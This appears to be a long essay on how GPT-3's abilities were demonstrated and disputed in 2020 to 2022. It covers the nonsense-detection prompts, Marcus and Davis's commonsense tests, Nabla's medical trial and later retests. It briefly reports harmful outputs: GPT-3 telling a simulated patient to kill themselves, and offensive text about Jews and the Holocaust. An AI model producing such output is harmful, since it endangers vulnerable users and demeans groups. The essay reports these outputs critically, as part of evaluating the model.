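This was a fairer demonstration than most of those from 2020, since rictic discarded nothing and the coin ruled out a pattern in the order of the questions. But rictic used text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that the base model of 2020 would have followed a one-sentence instruction.

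The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that GPT-3 was "perfectly able" to object to silly questions if asked nicely, in a passage preserved on an archive page titled *Douglas Hofstadter*. "Perfectly" overstated what one short session had shown, and other people soon got less clear-cut results. One LessWrong reader used the same prompt and got "yo be real" in response to sensible but obscure questions, such as who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and suspected that GPT-3 was treating anything it didn't know as nonsense.

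Davis (2022), a computer scientist who had worked with Gary Marcus on problems meant to expose GPT-3's weaknesses, including one about grape juice, had a related suspicion that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also thought the wording was flawed, because a person might well say "yo be real" to a meaningful question if nobody could be expected to know or care about the answer.

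Davis wrote a prompt that allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He included an example of each, then ran about two dozen questions with this prompt and published them all.

GPT-3 rejected three meaningful questions as nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also answered "I don't know" to many easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It gave definite answers to seven questions and got five right. Davis judged that, on a very small sample, GPT-3 told the three categories apart better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

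Davis's results support that verdict better than they support his suspicion about unusual questions. GPT-3 correctly answered "No" when he asked whether Lady Gaga's lawyer owns the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a very unusual question. If being unusual were enough to trigger "yo be real", GPT-3 should have rejected most of his list. Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, and GPT-3 gave wrong answers, not rejections, to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know".

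The three false rejections may simply be GPT-3 repeating the most recent reply, if Davis ran his questions as one continuous text. The rejected questions were the first three on his list, and they came directly after an example that ended in "yo be real".

The list also contained almost no real nonsense. The closest was a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, which GPT-3 rejected. Davis's test therefore measures how often GPT-3 rejected or avoided sensible questions, but provides very little evidence of how often it would have failed to reject nonsense.

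### What announcing the nonsense does

Cammarata, Sabeti, rictic and Davis told GPT-3 in the prompt that some questions would be nonsense. A reader of rictic's post argued that the warning makes the task so much easier that success doesn't answer Hofstadter's criticism.

The argument starts from how rare nonsense questions are. In ordinary text, perhaps 1 question in 10,000 is nonsense (the reader was guessing at the figure). After an announcement that some of the questions will be nonsense, a reasonable expectation might be 1 in 3. The question itself then provides evidence, and the strength of that evidence is how many times more likely such a question is to turn up among nonsense questions than among sensible ones. Multiplying the starting odds by this strength gives the final odds:

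odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

Being 80% sure that a question is nonsense means odds of 4 to 1. If the starting chance is 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, reaching 4 to 1 takes evidence of 8 to 1. If the starting chance is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999, it takes evidence of about 40,000 to 1. The announcement therefore accounts for a factor of about 5,000, and only the remaining factor of 8 has to come from the question.

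Superficial clues can supply that much evidence. A question might mix words from unrelated subjects, such as "Obama" and "prime number", or include a pair of words that rarely occur together, such as "transport" and "Egypt". A program could add up hundreds of these clues without containing anything like knowledge of what a bridge is or how big a country is. Evidence of 40,000 to 1 is much harder to assemble that way, but somebody who knows about bridges and countries has it as soon as they read the question. On this argument, Hofstadter and Bender's unannounced questions test understanding, while rictic's announced ones may test only the ability to spot such clues.

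In Sabeti's test, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to 14 of 15 nonsense questions (93%) and to 2 of the 26 sensible questions that had a knowable answer (8%). These results suggest that it was about 12 times as likely to give that reply to a nonsense question as to a sensible one, or less than 5 times as likely if the unknowable questions are included. The table shows how much the reply would change the chance that a question is nonsense, for different starting chances, if the same rates held.

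| Chance that a question is nonsense, before reading it | Evidence needed to be 80% sure | Chance that it is nonsense, after one "yo be real" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 3 | 8 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | about 400 to 1 | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 40,000 to 1 | 0.1% |

GPT-3 looks good on a test where a third of the questions are nonsense, but in ordinary use, where nonsense is rare, nearly all of its rejections would be mistakes. Sabeti's test couldn't have shown that GPT-3 was 40,000 times as likely to reject a nonsense question as a sensible one, even if it was, because that would take tens of thousands of sensible questions with hardly any false rejections. But the results that impressed people in 2020 are about what one would expect if GPT-3 relied on superficial clues and had been told to expect nonsense.

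The prompt told GPT-3 that some questions would be nonsense but not which ones. That warning alone would make it reject sensible and nonsense questions more often by the same amount, so the gap between 93% and 8% has to come from the network.

The reply also challenges the idea that unannounced questions are a clean test of understanding. GPT-3 predicts what the answerer in the text would write, so two things determine the chance of an objection:

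chance of an objection = chance that the question is nonsense × chance that this answerer objects to nonsense

Suppose the answerer in Lacker's prompt would object to 2% of nonsense questions and never to a sensible one. A perfect predictor that was certain the sun has no eyes should then object only 2% of the time when asked how many it has. It could still avoid a falsehood by answering "none", but a question about when Egypt crossed a bridge has no similar answer. Similarly, a student who bluffs through an exam may know that a question makes no sense. Du and Hu's results on impossible questions fit this account.

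GPT-3's absurd answers to nonsense questions when the prompt gave no warning of them, and its correct rejections when the prompt did, are both poor evidence of how much it understood. A better test would separate the effect of the warning from the ability to recognize nonsense. The prompt would portray an answerer who always objects to nonsense but rarely meets any, and the tester would hide one nonsense question among every hundred sensible ones and count how many sensible questions GPT-3 wrongly rejected. None of the people discussed above tried this.

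### Some prompt, the default, or a prompt chosen beforehand

Much of the disagreement came from the word "can". When someone wrote that GPT-3 can recognise nonsense, they might have meant any of these:

- It does so under some prompt.
- It does so by default, with the prompt and settings that an ordinary user gets.
- It does so under a prompt that the user could have chosen before knowing the right answers.

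A model has a capability if some prompt brings it out on many questions without giving the answers away. Capability in this sense is about what the network contains, and so about what better products or further training might bring out. By this standard, Branwen, Cammarata and Sabeti were right that GPT-3 could recognise a good deal of nonsense. LessWrong readers later reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter and Bender's examples without any special prompt. This is consistent with GPT-3 having had the ability, though ChatGPT was a different model.

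The other two meanings matter for reliability, and which one applies depends on the user. Most newcomers got the default behaviour, and so did Lacker, so his answers are good evidence of what newcomers could expect. Branwen's attitude that "the failure was mine" is sensible for an expert who enjoys adjusting prompts, but it is strange to expect it of a newcomer who used the prompt OpenAI supplied.

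A careful user or developer can write a better prompt, but must do so without knowing the answers to future questions. Sabeti could fix his prompt because he already knew that hard drives exist and that asking how they work is reasonable. Someone checking whether an unfamiliar term meant anything couldn't have known that the reply "yo be real" was a mistake. They also couldn't have relied on changing the prompt until GPT-3 gave an answer, because that method also gets answers to nonsense questions, such as the answer that there are two bonks in a quoit.

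*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) measured the same difficulty more generally. Earlier researchers had often chosen prompts by testing them on many extra examples with known answers, which someone with only a handful of examples wouldn't have. Prompts chosen using only a handful did slightly better on average than random ones and far worse than those chosen with the extra examples. The results also varied a lot, and the chosen option often did much worse than a random one. The paper concludes that earlier work may have "greatly overestimated" what language models can do from a few examples.

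The settings also have to be chosen beforehand. Another LessWrong reader repeated the question about Harding's great-grandparents with rictic's prompt and the default settings, and got three different couples and one "yo be real". This reader then had the software generate 20 replies to each of the remaining questions and keep the most probable one. The answers to several obscure questions improved. In the original run, GPT-3 had replied "yo be real" when asked how large a house the 19th-century American writer Lysander Spooner grew up in, but now it wrote that there was no record of the size. However, it now rejected a question about whether ten elephants can fit in a Tesla, which it had correctly answered "No" the first time.

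## Tests designed to make GPT-3 fail, and the argument about understanding

While GPT-3's defenders reworded its prompts until it succeeded, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis looked for prompts that would make it fail. In August 2020 they published 157 tests of everyday reasoning and argued that GPT-3 did not understand what it was writing about.

### Grape juice and a bathing suit

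Marcus and Davis had asked OpenAI for access so that they could run the tests themselves. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus recalls that OpenAI's Greg Brockman promised them an invitation with special priority but said it would take some time. The invitation never came, and Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the prompts for them. Marcus and Davis called OpenAI's conduct a serious breach of scientific ethics and complained that it had limited them to a small number of examples.

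On 22 August, Marcus and Davis presented six failures in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you can't smell anything because you have a bad cold, and you are very thirsty. The prompt ends with "So you", and GPT-3 continued with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus and Davis commented that GPT-3 seemed to assume grape juice was a poison, although the web has many recipes for the mixture and Ocean Spray sells it as a drink.

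In another prompt, you are a defence lawyer due in court. Your suit trousers are badly stained, but your bathing suit is clean and very stylish, an expensive piece of French couture that Isabel gave you for your birthday. The prompt ends as you decide what to wear. In GPT-3's continuation, you wear the bathing suit and a bailiff escorts you to the courtroom. Marcus and Davis pointed out that a real bailiff would probably keep you out, and that a judge who saw you might hold you in contempt.

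Marcus and Davis (2020) published the full log in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, which were nearly right or barely possible. The 157 tests used about 80 different prompts, because Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at his preferred settings, which included a temperature of 0.7.

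The settings made a large difference. By a tally of the log, GPT-3 succeeded in 48 of 82 tests at temperature 0 (59%) and 23 of 75 at the other settings (31%). Several of the extra failures start sensibly and then go off topic. For 22 of the prompts, GPT-3 succeeded at one setting and failed at another.

Two of these 22 were among the six failures in the magazine. In the first, a dining table has to go through a doorway that is too narrow, and the magazine printed GPT-3's suggestion of sawing the door in half. At the other setting, GPT-3 had suggested taking the table apart. In the second prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the printed continuation ends with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had written that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. Magazine readers could learn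 this only by following a link to the log.

### How Marcus and Davis chose and graded the tests

Marcus and Davis explain at the start of the log that they designed the prompts to be difficult for current language technology. They tested the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game answered reasonably. They kept no record of the ones they dropped. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged other researchers from using the collection to measure progress.

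The blogger nostalgebraist agreed that the totals were meaningless and thought the individual results were also highly misleading. There could have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. If AI Dungeon and ordinary GPT-3 had behaved identically, the filter would have left only failures. The 45% success rate therefore depended heavily on how the two differed, which nobody outside the companies understood well.

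A hundred to one is hard to believe, since Marcus and Davis would have had to write about 7,000 prompts by hand. But if they dropped only one prompt for every one they kept, and GPT-3 would have handled all the dropped ones, its success rate on the whole set would have been about 73% instead of 45%.

They disclosed the selection, so they can't be accused of hiding it, and they never claimed to have measured how often GPT-3 fails. But the magazine article mentions neither AI Dungeon nor the 71 successes, and it says that major problems were "immediately evident" in every kind of reasoning they tested. Someone who read only the article would probably conclude that GPT-3 failed most of the time, and the tests can't show whether it did.

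Nostalgebraist also objected to the grading. In one prompt, a restaurant forgets to bring you a spoon and you try to drink your soup with your eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued that you have to ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis failed this answer because nobody does that in a restaurant, though nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either. When GPT-3 turned the grape juice story into one where your brother catches you drinking, Marcus and Davis objected that he had no reason to look concerned, but a story can supply the reason later.

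These complaints are fair, but they apply to only some of the failures. Other answers would be wrong in any wider story. In one arithmetic prompt, someone puts 15 trophies on a shelf, sells five and adds a new one, and GPT-3 gave the total as 15. In another, GPT-3 described packing an eight-inch plate in a five-inch box.

### From absurd answers to absent understanding

The argument in MIT Technology Review has four premises:

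1. GPT-3 often continues simple stories about everyday life in ways that make no sense.
2. A system that understood the stories would work out what was likely to happen. It would infer that grape juice is a drink and that the mixture is safe.
3. GPT-3 learns only how people use words in relation to other words, and this explains its mistakes. "You are now dead" appears because similar phrases often follow a passage like the one in the prompt.
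4. GPT-2 made the same kinds of mistakes, so a hundred times more training data has helped only a little.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 has "only the dimmest sense" of what words mean and no sense at all of how they relate to the world, and that nobody should trust its advice. The claim about understanding depends on all the argument's other premises, but the warning about trust requires only the premise that GPT-3 often makes mistakes, which measurements of its accuracy support.

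The log contains better evidence for Marcus and Davis's explanation than the example they printed. They also ran the cranberry juice prompt with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three of these stories and died in the grape juice story. At the other settings, the drink with bleach "tastes OK", the first sip of the one with lubricant is fine, and the ones with suntan lotion and grape juice taste a little funny. The endings did not separate the harmful drinks from the safe one in either case. Marcus and Davis counted the three hospital endings as successes, but if the wording of the story produced the death by grape juice, it may have produced those endings as well.

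However, the wording of this story would mislead people too. In a story, a careless addition, a lost sense of smell and a great thirst usually foreshadow a poisoning. When Summers-Stay ran the corrected version of the prompt, GPT-3 followed the death with a moral about making sure you know what you are drinking, which the magazine left out. GPT-3 may have been continuing a cautionary tale. The tale was a poor one because grape juice isn't poisonous, but a program that predicts stories could write it without storing the claim that grape juice is poisonous.

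Finding out what GPT-3 had learned about grape juice requires a different prompt, and Marcus and Davis report the result of trying one. The reworded prompt explains that some mixtures have serious consequences while others are fine, repeats the story, and asks whether the mixture is dangerous or safe. GPT-3 correctly chose safe.

They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, and Arram Sabeti ran into the same difficulty with his prompts. But it doesn't support their stronger claim. If one wording reliably produces the right answer and another doesn't, the network contains some information about grape juice, whether or not a user can find the right wording.

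The reworded prompt is also weak evidence for the other side. It offers two options, so a guess would be right half the time, and the log does not include it, so readers can't tell how many other wordings failed first. Replacing the grape juice with bleach in the same multiple-choice question would be an obvious check. If GPT-3 also called that mixture safe, its correct answer about grape juice would not be evidence of understanding.

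Scott Alexander disputed the premise that a system with understanding would avoid such mistakes. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* describes asking a five-year-old Marcus's questions. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. She was only one child, and her mistakes may have had different causes. But nobody would conclude from her score that she had no understanding of the world, so GPT-3's score alone can't show that it had none. The argument also depends on explaining GPT-3's mistakes by its use of word patterns, and in 2020 nobody outside OpenAI could look inside the network to check that explanation.

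GPT-3 still made mistakes in the categories Marcus had named for GPT-2, but it no longer made many of the particular mistakes he had used to define them. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of GPT-2's failures, including one in which it added one trophy to two and got five. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on LessWrong, describes trying those examples on GPT-3 with a prompt in which the physicist Stephen Hawking answers the questions. GPT-3 handled all of them well.

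### Indifference to truth

Marcus and Davis also called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit". The philosopher Raphaël Millière developed that idea more carefully in *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (Nautilus, 2020), using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech intended to persuade without regard for truth. Unlike liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, bullshitters mix true and false statements without caring which are which.

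GPT-3 fits only half of this definition. As Millière says, it doesn't intend to persuade anyone, but it does lack any intrinsic concern for whether its text is true. A reader who doesn't check the facts therefore can't assume a statement is right because it sounds right. He adds that a good prompt can nudge GPT-3 towards accuracy.

A human bullshitter is indifferent to truth but may still understand a subject well. Millière allowed that GPT-3 might have acquired "its own form of semantic competence", but he doubted that it represented meanings as people do. Children learn the word "dog" partly by seeing dogs, whereas GPT-3 learned only from text. He thought this explained its trouble with the physical features of familiar objects.

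Summers-Stay told Marcus and Davis something similar while they were writing. He compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character, knows the world only from books, and fakes whatever he doesn't know. This comparison explains the bathing suit answer at least as well as a lack of understanding does. An improviser who hears about stained trousers and a stylish French bathing suit would choose the bathing suit because it fits the scene. The comparison also explains why uncertainty prompts worked, since they gave GPT-3 a character who objects to nonsense.

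### Questions that would identify a machine

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti called a question reversible if its answer might reveal whether it came from a person or a machine. They thought that mathematical, factual and yes-or-no questions were irreversible, because either source could give the same answer. They considered questions that require an understanding of meaning and context, especially ones that depend on experience of the world, more likely to be reversible. They put some of these to GPT-3 and judged from its answers that it lacked such understanding.

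A critique published in 2022 in the journal *Minds and Machines* argues that the testers had not really asked GPT-3 a question. They entered the question as bare text, and GPT-3 went on to produce irrelevant text. When the same question was placed in a prompt that called for an answer, the most probable continuation was the sensible reply, "one".

The critique also replaces the division into two kinds of question with a measure. If a judge starts with even odds that the respondent is human, then after an answer

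P(human | answer) = P(answer | human) / (P(answer | human) + P(answer | machine)).

Even a yes-or-no question can help distinguish a person from a machine. If 90% of people would answer "no" to a question and a machine would do so half the time, a "no" raises the chance that the respondent is human from 50% to 64%, and a "yes" lowers it to 17%. On the television quiz *What's My Line?* in 1957, a blindfolded panellist asked Salvador Dalí whether he was a human being because he had said yes to so many questions.

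By this measure, any question that people and the machine tend to answer differently helps identify the machine. GPT-3 made mistakes in sums with large round numbers that most people find easy, so arithmetic could give it away. Arithmetic could also give away a model with a built-in calculator, because it would never make a mistake. This measure improves the original proposal as a way to identify a machine, but it can't settle whether the machine understands anything, since a machine can fail to pass as human by answering too well.

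The critique explains GPT-3's senseless answers much as Millière does. GPT-3's training text describes many imagined worlds as well as the real one, and the training rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true. For example, "You are now dead" is a plausible way to continue a story about a suspicious drink, even though grape juice is not deadly. The critique concludes that GPT-3 could perform various tasks involving meaning, but not the task of telling the truth.

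### GPT-3 as a medical assistant

Marcus and Davis designed their prompts to be difficult, while a team of doctors and engineers at the health technology company Nabla gave GPT-3 tasks that a clinic might want done. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, describes six tasks, roughly in order of medical risk. OpenAI's guidelines already classed healthcare as high-stakes and did not support using the model for diagnosis.

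| Task | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Booking appointments | GPT-3 managed simple bookings, but lost track of a patient's 6 pm limit and offered 7 pm. |
| Checking insurance | It found the $10 charge for an X-ray in a four-page table, but couldn't add up the charges for several examinations. |
| Mental health support | It told a simulated patient to commit suicide. In another conversation, it recommended recycling as a way to relieve stress. |
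| Summarising medical documents | It oversimplified dangerously and had trouble linking causes to consequences. |
| Answering medical questions | It gave right and wrong answers in equally good English, with no references for a doctor to check. |
| Diagnosis | It overlooked a girl's fever and mentioned a rash she didn't have. In another case, it missed a blood clot in the lung. |

Nabla's simulated patient asked GPT-3 whether they should kill themselves, and it answered, "I think you should." Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, cited this exchange in a post on 27 October 2020. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) reported his view that other approaches made better dialogue systems.

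Riera and colleagues printed examples without counting how often each task went wrong, so their trial doesn't give a failure rate either. For some tasks the rate hardly matters, because a clinic could not use a program that encourages suicide even once in a thousand conversations. The team compared GPT-3 with ELIZA, the rule-based chat program of the 1960s, whose developers controlled every reply and could be certain that none was harmful.

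The failures also came from ordinary requests. GPT-3 forgot a time the patient had mentioned a few messages earlier, and nobody had to search for strange situations or filter the prompts through a game to find this. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against trusting GPT-3 than the bathing suit example, although it reveals less about why GPT-3 failed. Riera and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help significantly in healthcare. They did think it could help with burnout by chatting with doctors at the end of a busy day, which is surprisingly optimistic given how its conversation with the simulated patient went.

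### Gary Smith's changing answers

In January 2022, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It answered yes twice, once with a remark about spiral stairs. It also answered no once and "That depends. Do you have a TV?" once. Repeating the question was useful because any single reply would have given a false impression of what GPT-3 usually said.

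On 18 March Smith tried again and got the same sensible warning twice. In January, a question about a link between Donald Trump's tweets and the temperature in Pyongyang had produced eight silly explanations. Now the reply was always that there was no known reason for the correlation. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), Smith noted that OpenAI had used contractors to help train InstructGPT, and suggested that they had written good answers to his questions by hand.

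New questions seemed to confirm this. On 18 March GPT-3 answered that there was "no definitive answer" to whether he should start a campfire with a match or a bat. On 19 March it told him to use a match. Six other poor or evasive answers also improved overnight. But when he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, GPT-3 was evasive again. He took this as proof that the contractors had fixed only the answers to the exact questions he had asked.

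OpenAI told the reporter Katyanna Quach that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. The change between January and March happened because OpenAI made the InstructGPT models its default in January. The contractors had affected the answers only by helping to train those models.

The overnight changes are harder to explain. GPT-3's answers varied from run to run, and a reader who asked the campfire question several times got different replies, including that either a match or a bat would do. Smith had also picked questions that went badly on the first day, so a second try was likely to look like an improvement. Chance could explain all seven improvements if GPT-3 usually answered these questions well. If it did so 90% of the time, all seven second answers would be good about 48% of the time. At 70%, that falls to 8%. OpenAI may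 also have changed the model or its settings without announcing it. Running each question twenty times on each day would probably have shown whether the improvements came from chance or from such a change.

### Retests of the old failures

Alexander started a larger argument in June 2022 with *My Bet*, in which he described a recurring cycle. Someone shows off a new model, a critic such as Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails, and the next model does those tasks easily. To illustrate this, he gave a newer version of GPT-3 the prompts that earlier models had failed. It got five to seven of Marcus's nine GPT-2 examples right, depending on how strict the marking was, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the failures in the magazine.

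Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that he had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. They reran 80 prompts from their whole collection. The table gives the results for the six printed failures in both retests and at the other setting in 2020.

| Prompt | Other setting, 2020 | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
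| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grape juice | Failure | Right | Flawed |
| Table and doorway | Success | Right | Success |
| Bathing suit | Failure | Half right | Failure |
| Present for Jack | Failure | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | Not run | Right | Success |
| Lemonade and cigarette | Success | Right | Success |

Two of Alexander's four clear fixes, the table and the lemonade, were prompts that the original GPT-3 had already answered correctly at another setting. The other two were the grape juice and the clothes. Davis and Marcus got a slightly odd answer to the grape juice prompt, that the drink wasn't going to taste great. Six items chosen this way are very weak evidence of how much GPT-3 had improved.

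In 2022, Davis and Marcus counted successes on 40 of the 80 prompts (50%), compared with 45% in 2020. They called this only a slight improvement, although the answers were less bizarre and kept to the subject better. Some answers were worse. For example, in 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that a log with six frogs has seven after two leave and three join, but in 2022 it said five.

Their comparison probably understates the improvement. They ran the 2022 tests at a temperature of 0.7, but the 45% figure for 2020 combines tests at 0.7 with tests at 0, where GPT-3 did much better. GPT-3 succeeded in only 31% of the 2020 tests at 0.7, so the change at the same temperature is from 31% to 50%. They may also have marked more strictly the second time, and the other settings weren't identical. Even so, this is a sizeable gain in two years, although half of the answers were still not good enough.

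In his reply to Alexander, Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up. He also said OpenAI might have added the published examples to its training data. Alexander had tried to rule this out by testing a similar example alongside each original, and he found no sign that OpenAI had patched the originals. His title, "AI Size Solves Flubs", attributes the improvement to size, but the newer version had also been trained to follow instructions, and his results can't separate the two effects.

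Marcus cared about whether the general problem remained, and Davis soon found new cases of it. One prompt in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) says that Sally's cow died yesterday and asks when it will be alive again. GPT-3 answered that someone must bury the cow, that a new one takes nine months to be born, and that the cow will therefore be alive in nine months. Davis describes the collection as somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but it also includes a version that asks whether the cow will ever be alive again, and GPT-3 correctly answered that it never will. The word "when" assumes that the cow will come back to life, and GPT-3's answer kept that assumption, much as its answer had when Lacker asked about the sun's eyes.

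In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the online post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 of the examples Alexander had used. Readers suspected that the examples were in GPT-4's training text. One reader rephrased a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the pages containing the examples mostly showed GPT-3's wrong continuations, so a model that merely copied those pages should repeat the mistakes.

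When a newer model gets both an old example and new versions of it right, the old mistake can't have been an unavoidable result of learning from text. That counts against the strongest reading of Marcus and Davis's argument, but it doesn't show how often the newer model makes other mistakes of the same kind. A critic who can try unlimited prompts will find some of those in any imperfect model. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. The two sides could have settled more by agreeing on a set of new questions and predicting the percentage a future model would get right.

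Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and might beat a ten-year-old at them. By late 2026 this had largely come true for questions in text. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test by Kelly and colleagues of easy questions modelled on embarrassing failures, found that the best models were nearly always right on a single try, and that most wrong answers involved pictures. The same models did noticeably worse when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question, so Marcus's complaint that these systems aren't stable has held up better than his specific examples.

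## How researchers and general readers took the demonstrations

Experts read the same GPT-3 outputs in opposite ways in 2020, and some were as excited as anyone. Ordinary newspaper readers found fault with the Guardian essay on the day it appeared. It is therefore too simple to say that GPT-3 fooled the public while experts saw through it.

People's reactions depended heavily on what they could see of GPT-3. Those with an API account could test outputs themselves. Many specialists had no account and relied on a consumer product or other people's posts, and most of the public saw only a screenshot or a headline.

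### People who could rerun a prompt

Some people became more excited once they had access to GPT-3. Arram Sabeti tweeted, "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future", which MIT Technology Review said fairly summarized the mood on social media in mid-July. AIhub, a website about AI research, collected tweets from that summer, including one from 22 July in which Amjad Masad of the programming company Replit announced that he had just got access and already had a working product that explained what a piece of code did.

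Other people used their access to look for problems. In August, Abubakar Abid was shocked at how hard it was to get GPT-3 to write about Muslims without mentioning violence. He then tried different formats, but the results were not much better. These repeated attempts make his complaint stronger than a single screenshot would, though he didn't publish a count of the results. Janelle Shane, who often posted language models' output, wrote that she filtered out problematic text as best she could before sharing anything.

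Sam Altman, who also had access to GPT-3, tweeted that the hype was "way too much." The rest of his tweet, which is quoted less often, was less dismissive. He called GPT-3 impressive, said it had "serious weaknesses" and sometimes made very silly mistakes, and described it as "just a very early glimpse" of how AI would change the world. Everything he said about the model was true, though a company can gain by lowering expectations before it starts selling something.

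Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, ran experiments on GPT-3 and called it surprising. "It is hard to figure out exactly what this thing is doing," she said in a news article preserved by News Sniffer. Her experiments didn't settle the question because the API showed the text GPT-3 wrote but not how the system produced it.

### Specialists without an account

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, criticized GPT-3 after trying an application that used it to write a tweet about any word. He entered the words "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust" and posted the offensive results on 18 July. He called GPT-3 "surprising and creative" but unsafe. Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* reports that he thought OpenAI might have released the API too early. Altman replied that OpenAI shared the concern, which was a large part of why it had started with a beta and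 reviewed applications before they could go live.

Neither of them disputed the outputs, but they disagreed about whether a small release was a responsible way to find such problems. Outputs from four hand-picked words can't show how often GPT-3 produced hateful text, but Pesenti's argument that a public tweet generator should never write a cruel joke about the Holocaust didn't depend on how often it happened.

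The philosopher Raphaël Millière had GPT-3 write a response to philosophers who had written about it, using the game AI Dungeon because he had no API account. He said he had cherry-picked in two ways, by replacing some sentences with later attempts and by sharing only the two most interesting responses. He still found the results "quite remarkable". He said that a serious assessment would need the API, many trials of each task and no cherry-picking, and that most researchers couldn't do this.

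Some researchers judged GPT-3 by published test scores rather than demonstrations. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) mentions readers who felt that GPT-3's conversations and stories were so good that they must be "real" in some way. In response, the paper cites results on RACE, a reading comprehension test taken from English exams for Chinese students. GPT-3 scored 47% and 58% on the two versions, while the best models scored about 90% and 93%. The paper concludes that a model may write a fitting continuation of a passage without completely understanding it. Most of the best models had been trained specifically for such tests, so the gap exaggerates GPT-3's weakness. But the scores come from a fixed set of questions, so they are much better evidence about comprehension than stories that people chose to post.

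Rachael Tatman, who works on language technology, objected on 10 August to a student's suggestion that GPT-3 had answered a medical question by reasoning. She wrote that language models "simply do not do that" and begged people not to use them for medical advice. Nabla's trial soon showed that her warning was sound. But her claim that language models do not reason was much more certain than the evidence justified in 2020, when nobody outside OpenAI could examine the network.

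Specialists were not generally sceptical either. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. One said the steady improvement with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected the improvement to continue in models much larger than GPT-3.

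### Nine philosophers on the same model

The best record of disagreement among specialists comes from Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. In July 2020 it published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, nine short pieces by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, together with readers' comments.

David Chalmers of New York University, known for his work on consciousness, thought GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence". He was impressed that it could pick up a task from a few examples, write short programs, and play chess and Go, though not especially well. He also cited letter puzzles that Mitchell had tried on it, such as what iijjkk should change to if abc changes to abd. GPT-3 gave the sensible answer, iijjll. Chalmers said GPT-3 was not as good at these puzzles as the program Mitchell had spent years writing for them, but was still remarkable for a system with no special training. He thought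 human-level AI was probably still decades away, though closer than it had seemed.

Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh agreed that GPT-3 performed well over a striking range of tasks, including writing code, but denied that this was progress towards understanding. She described understanding as a lifelong labour of building and maintaining a connected view of the world, and said GPT-3 started afresh each time. As an example, she cited an essay Millière had asked it to write on whether AI can be conscious, in which it reversed its position every few sentences. She called its prose "pretty good bullshit" and predicted that a more powerful version would fail in the same ways.

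Chalmers and Vallor largely agreed about what GPT-3 could do. Chalmers wrote that its work was full of mistakes and, like Vallor, doubted that a system without perception or action could understand happiness or anger. They disagreed about whether broad but unreliable performance is early evidence of intelligence. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour and cared most about where the models were heading, so later models bear on his view, and they have supported it. Vallor predicted that the failures would persist, and models that can keep to one position through a long essay count against that prediction. They don't count against her definition of understanding, which doesn't depend on performance.

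One reader complained in the comments that several contributors had called GPT-3's processing mindless without much argument. The reader wrote that the network has to build many internal representations of every word and of how the words relate in order to continue a long document well. The reader admitted that nobody yet knew whether these representations resembled anything in a human brain.

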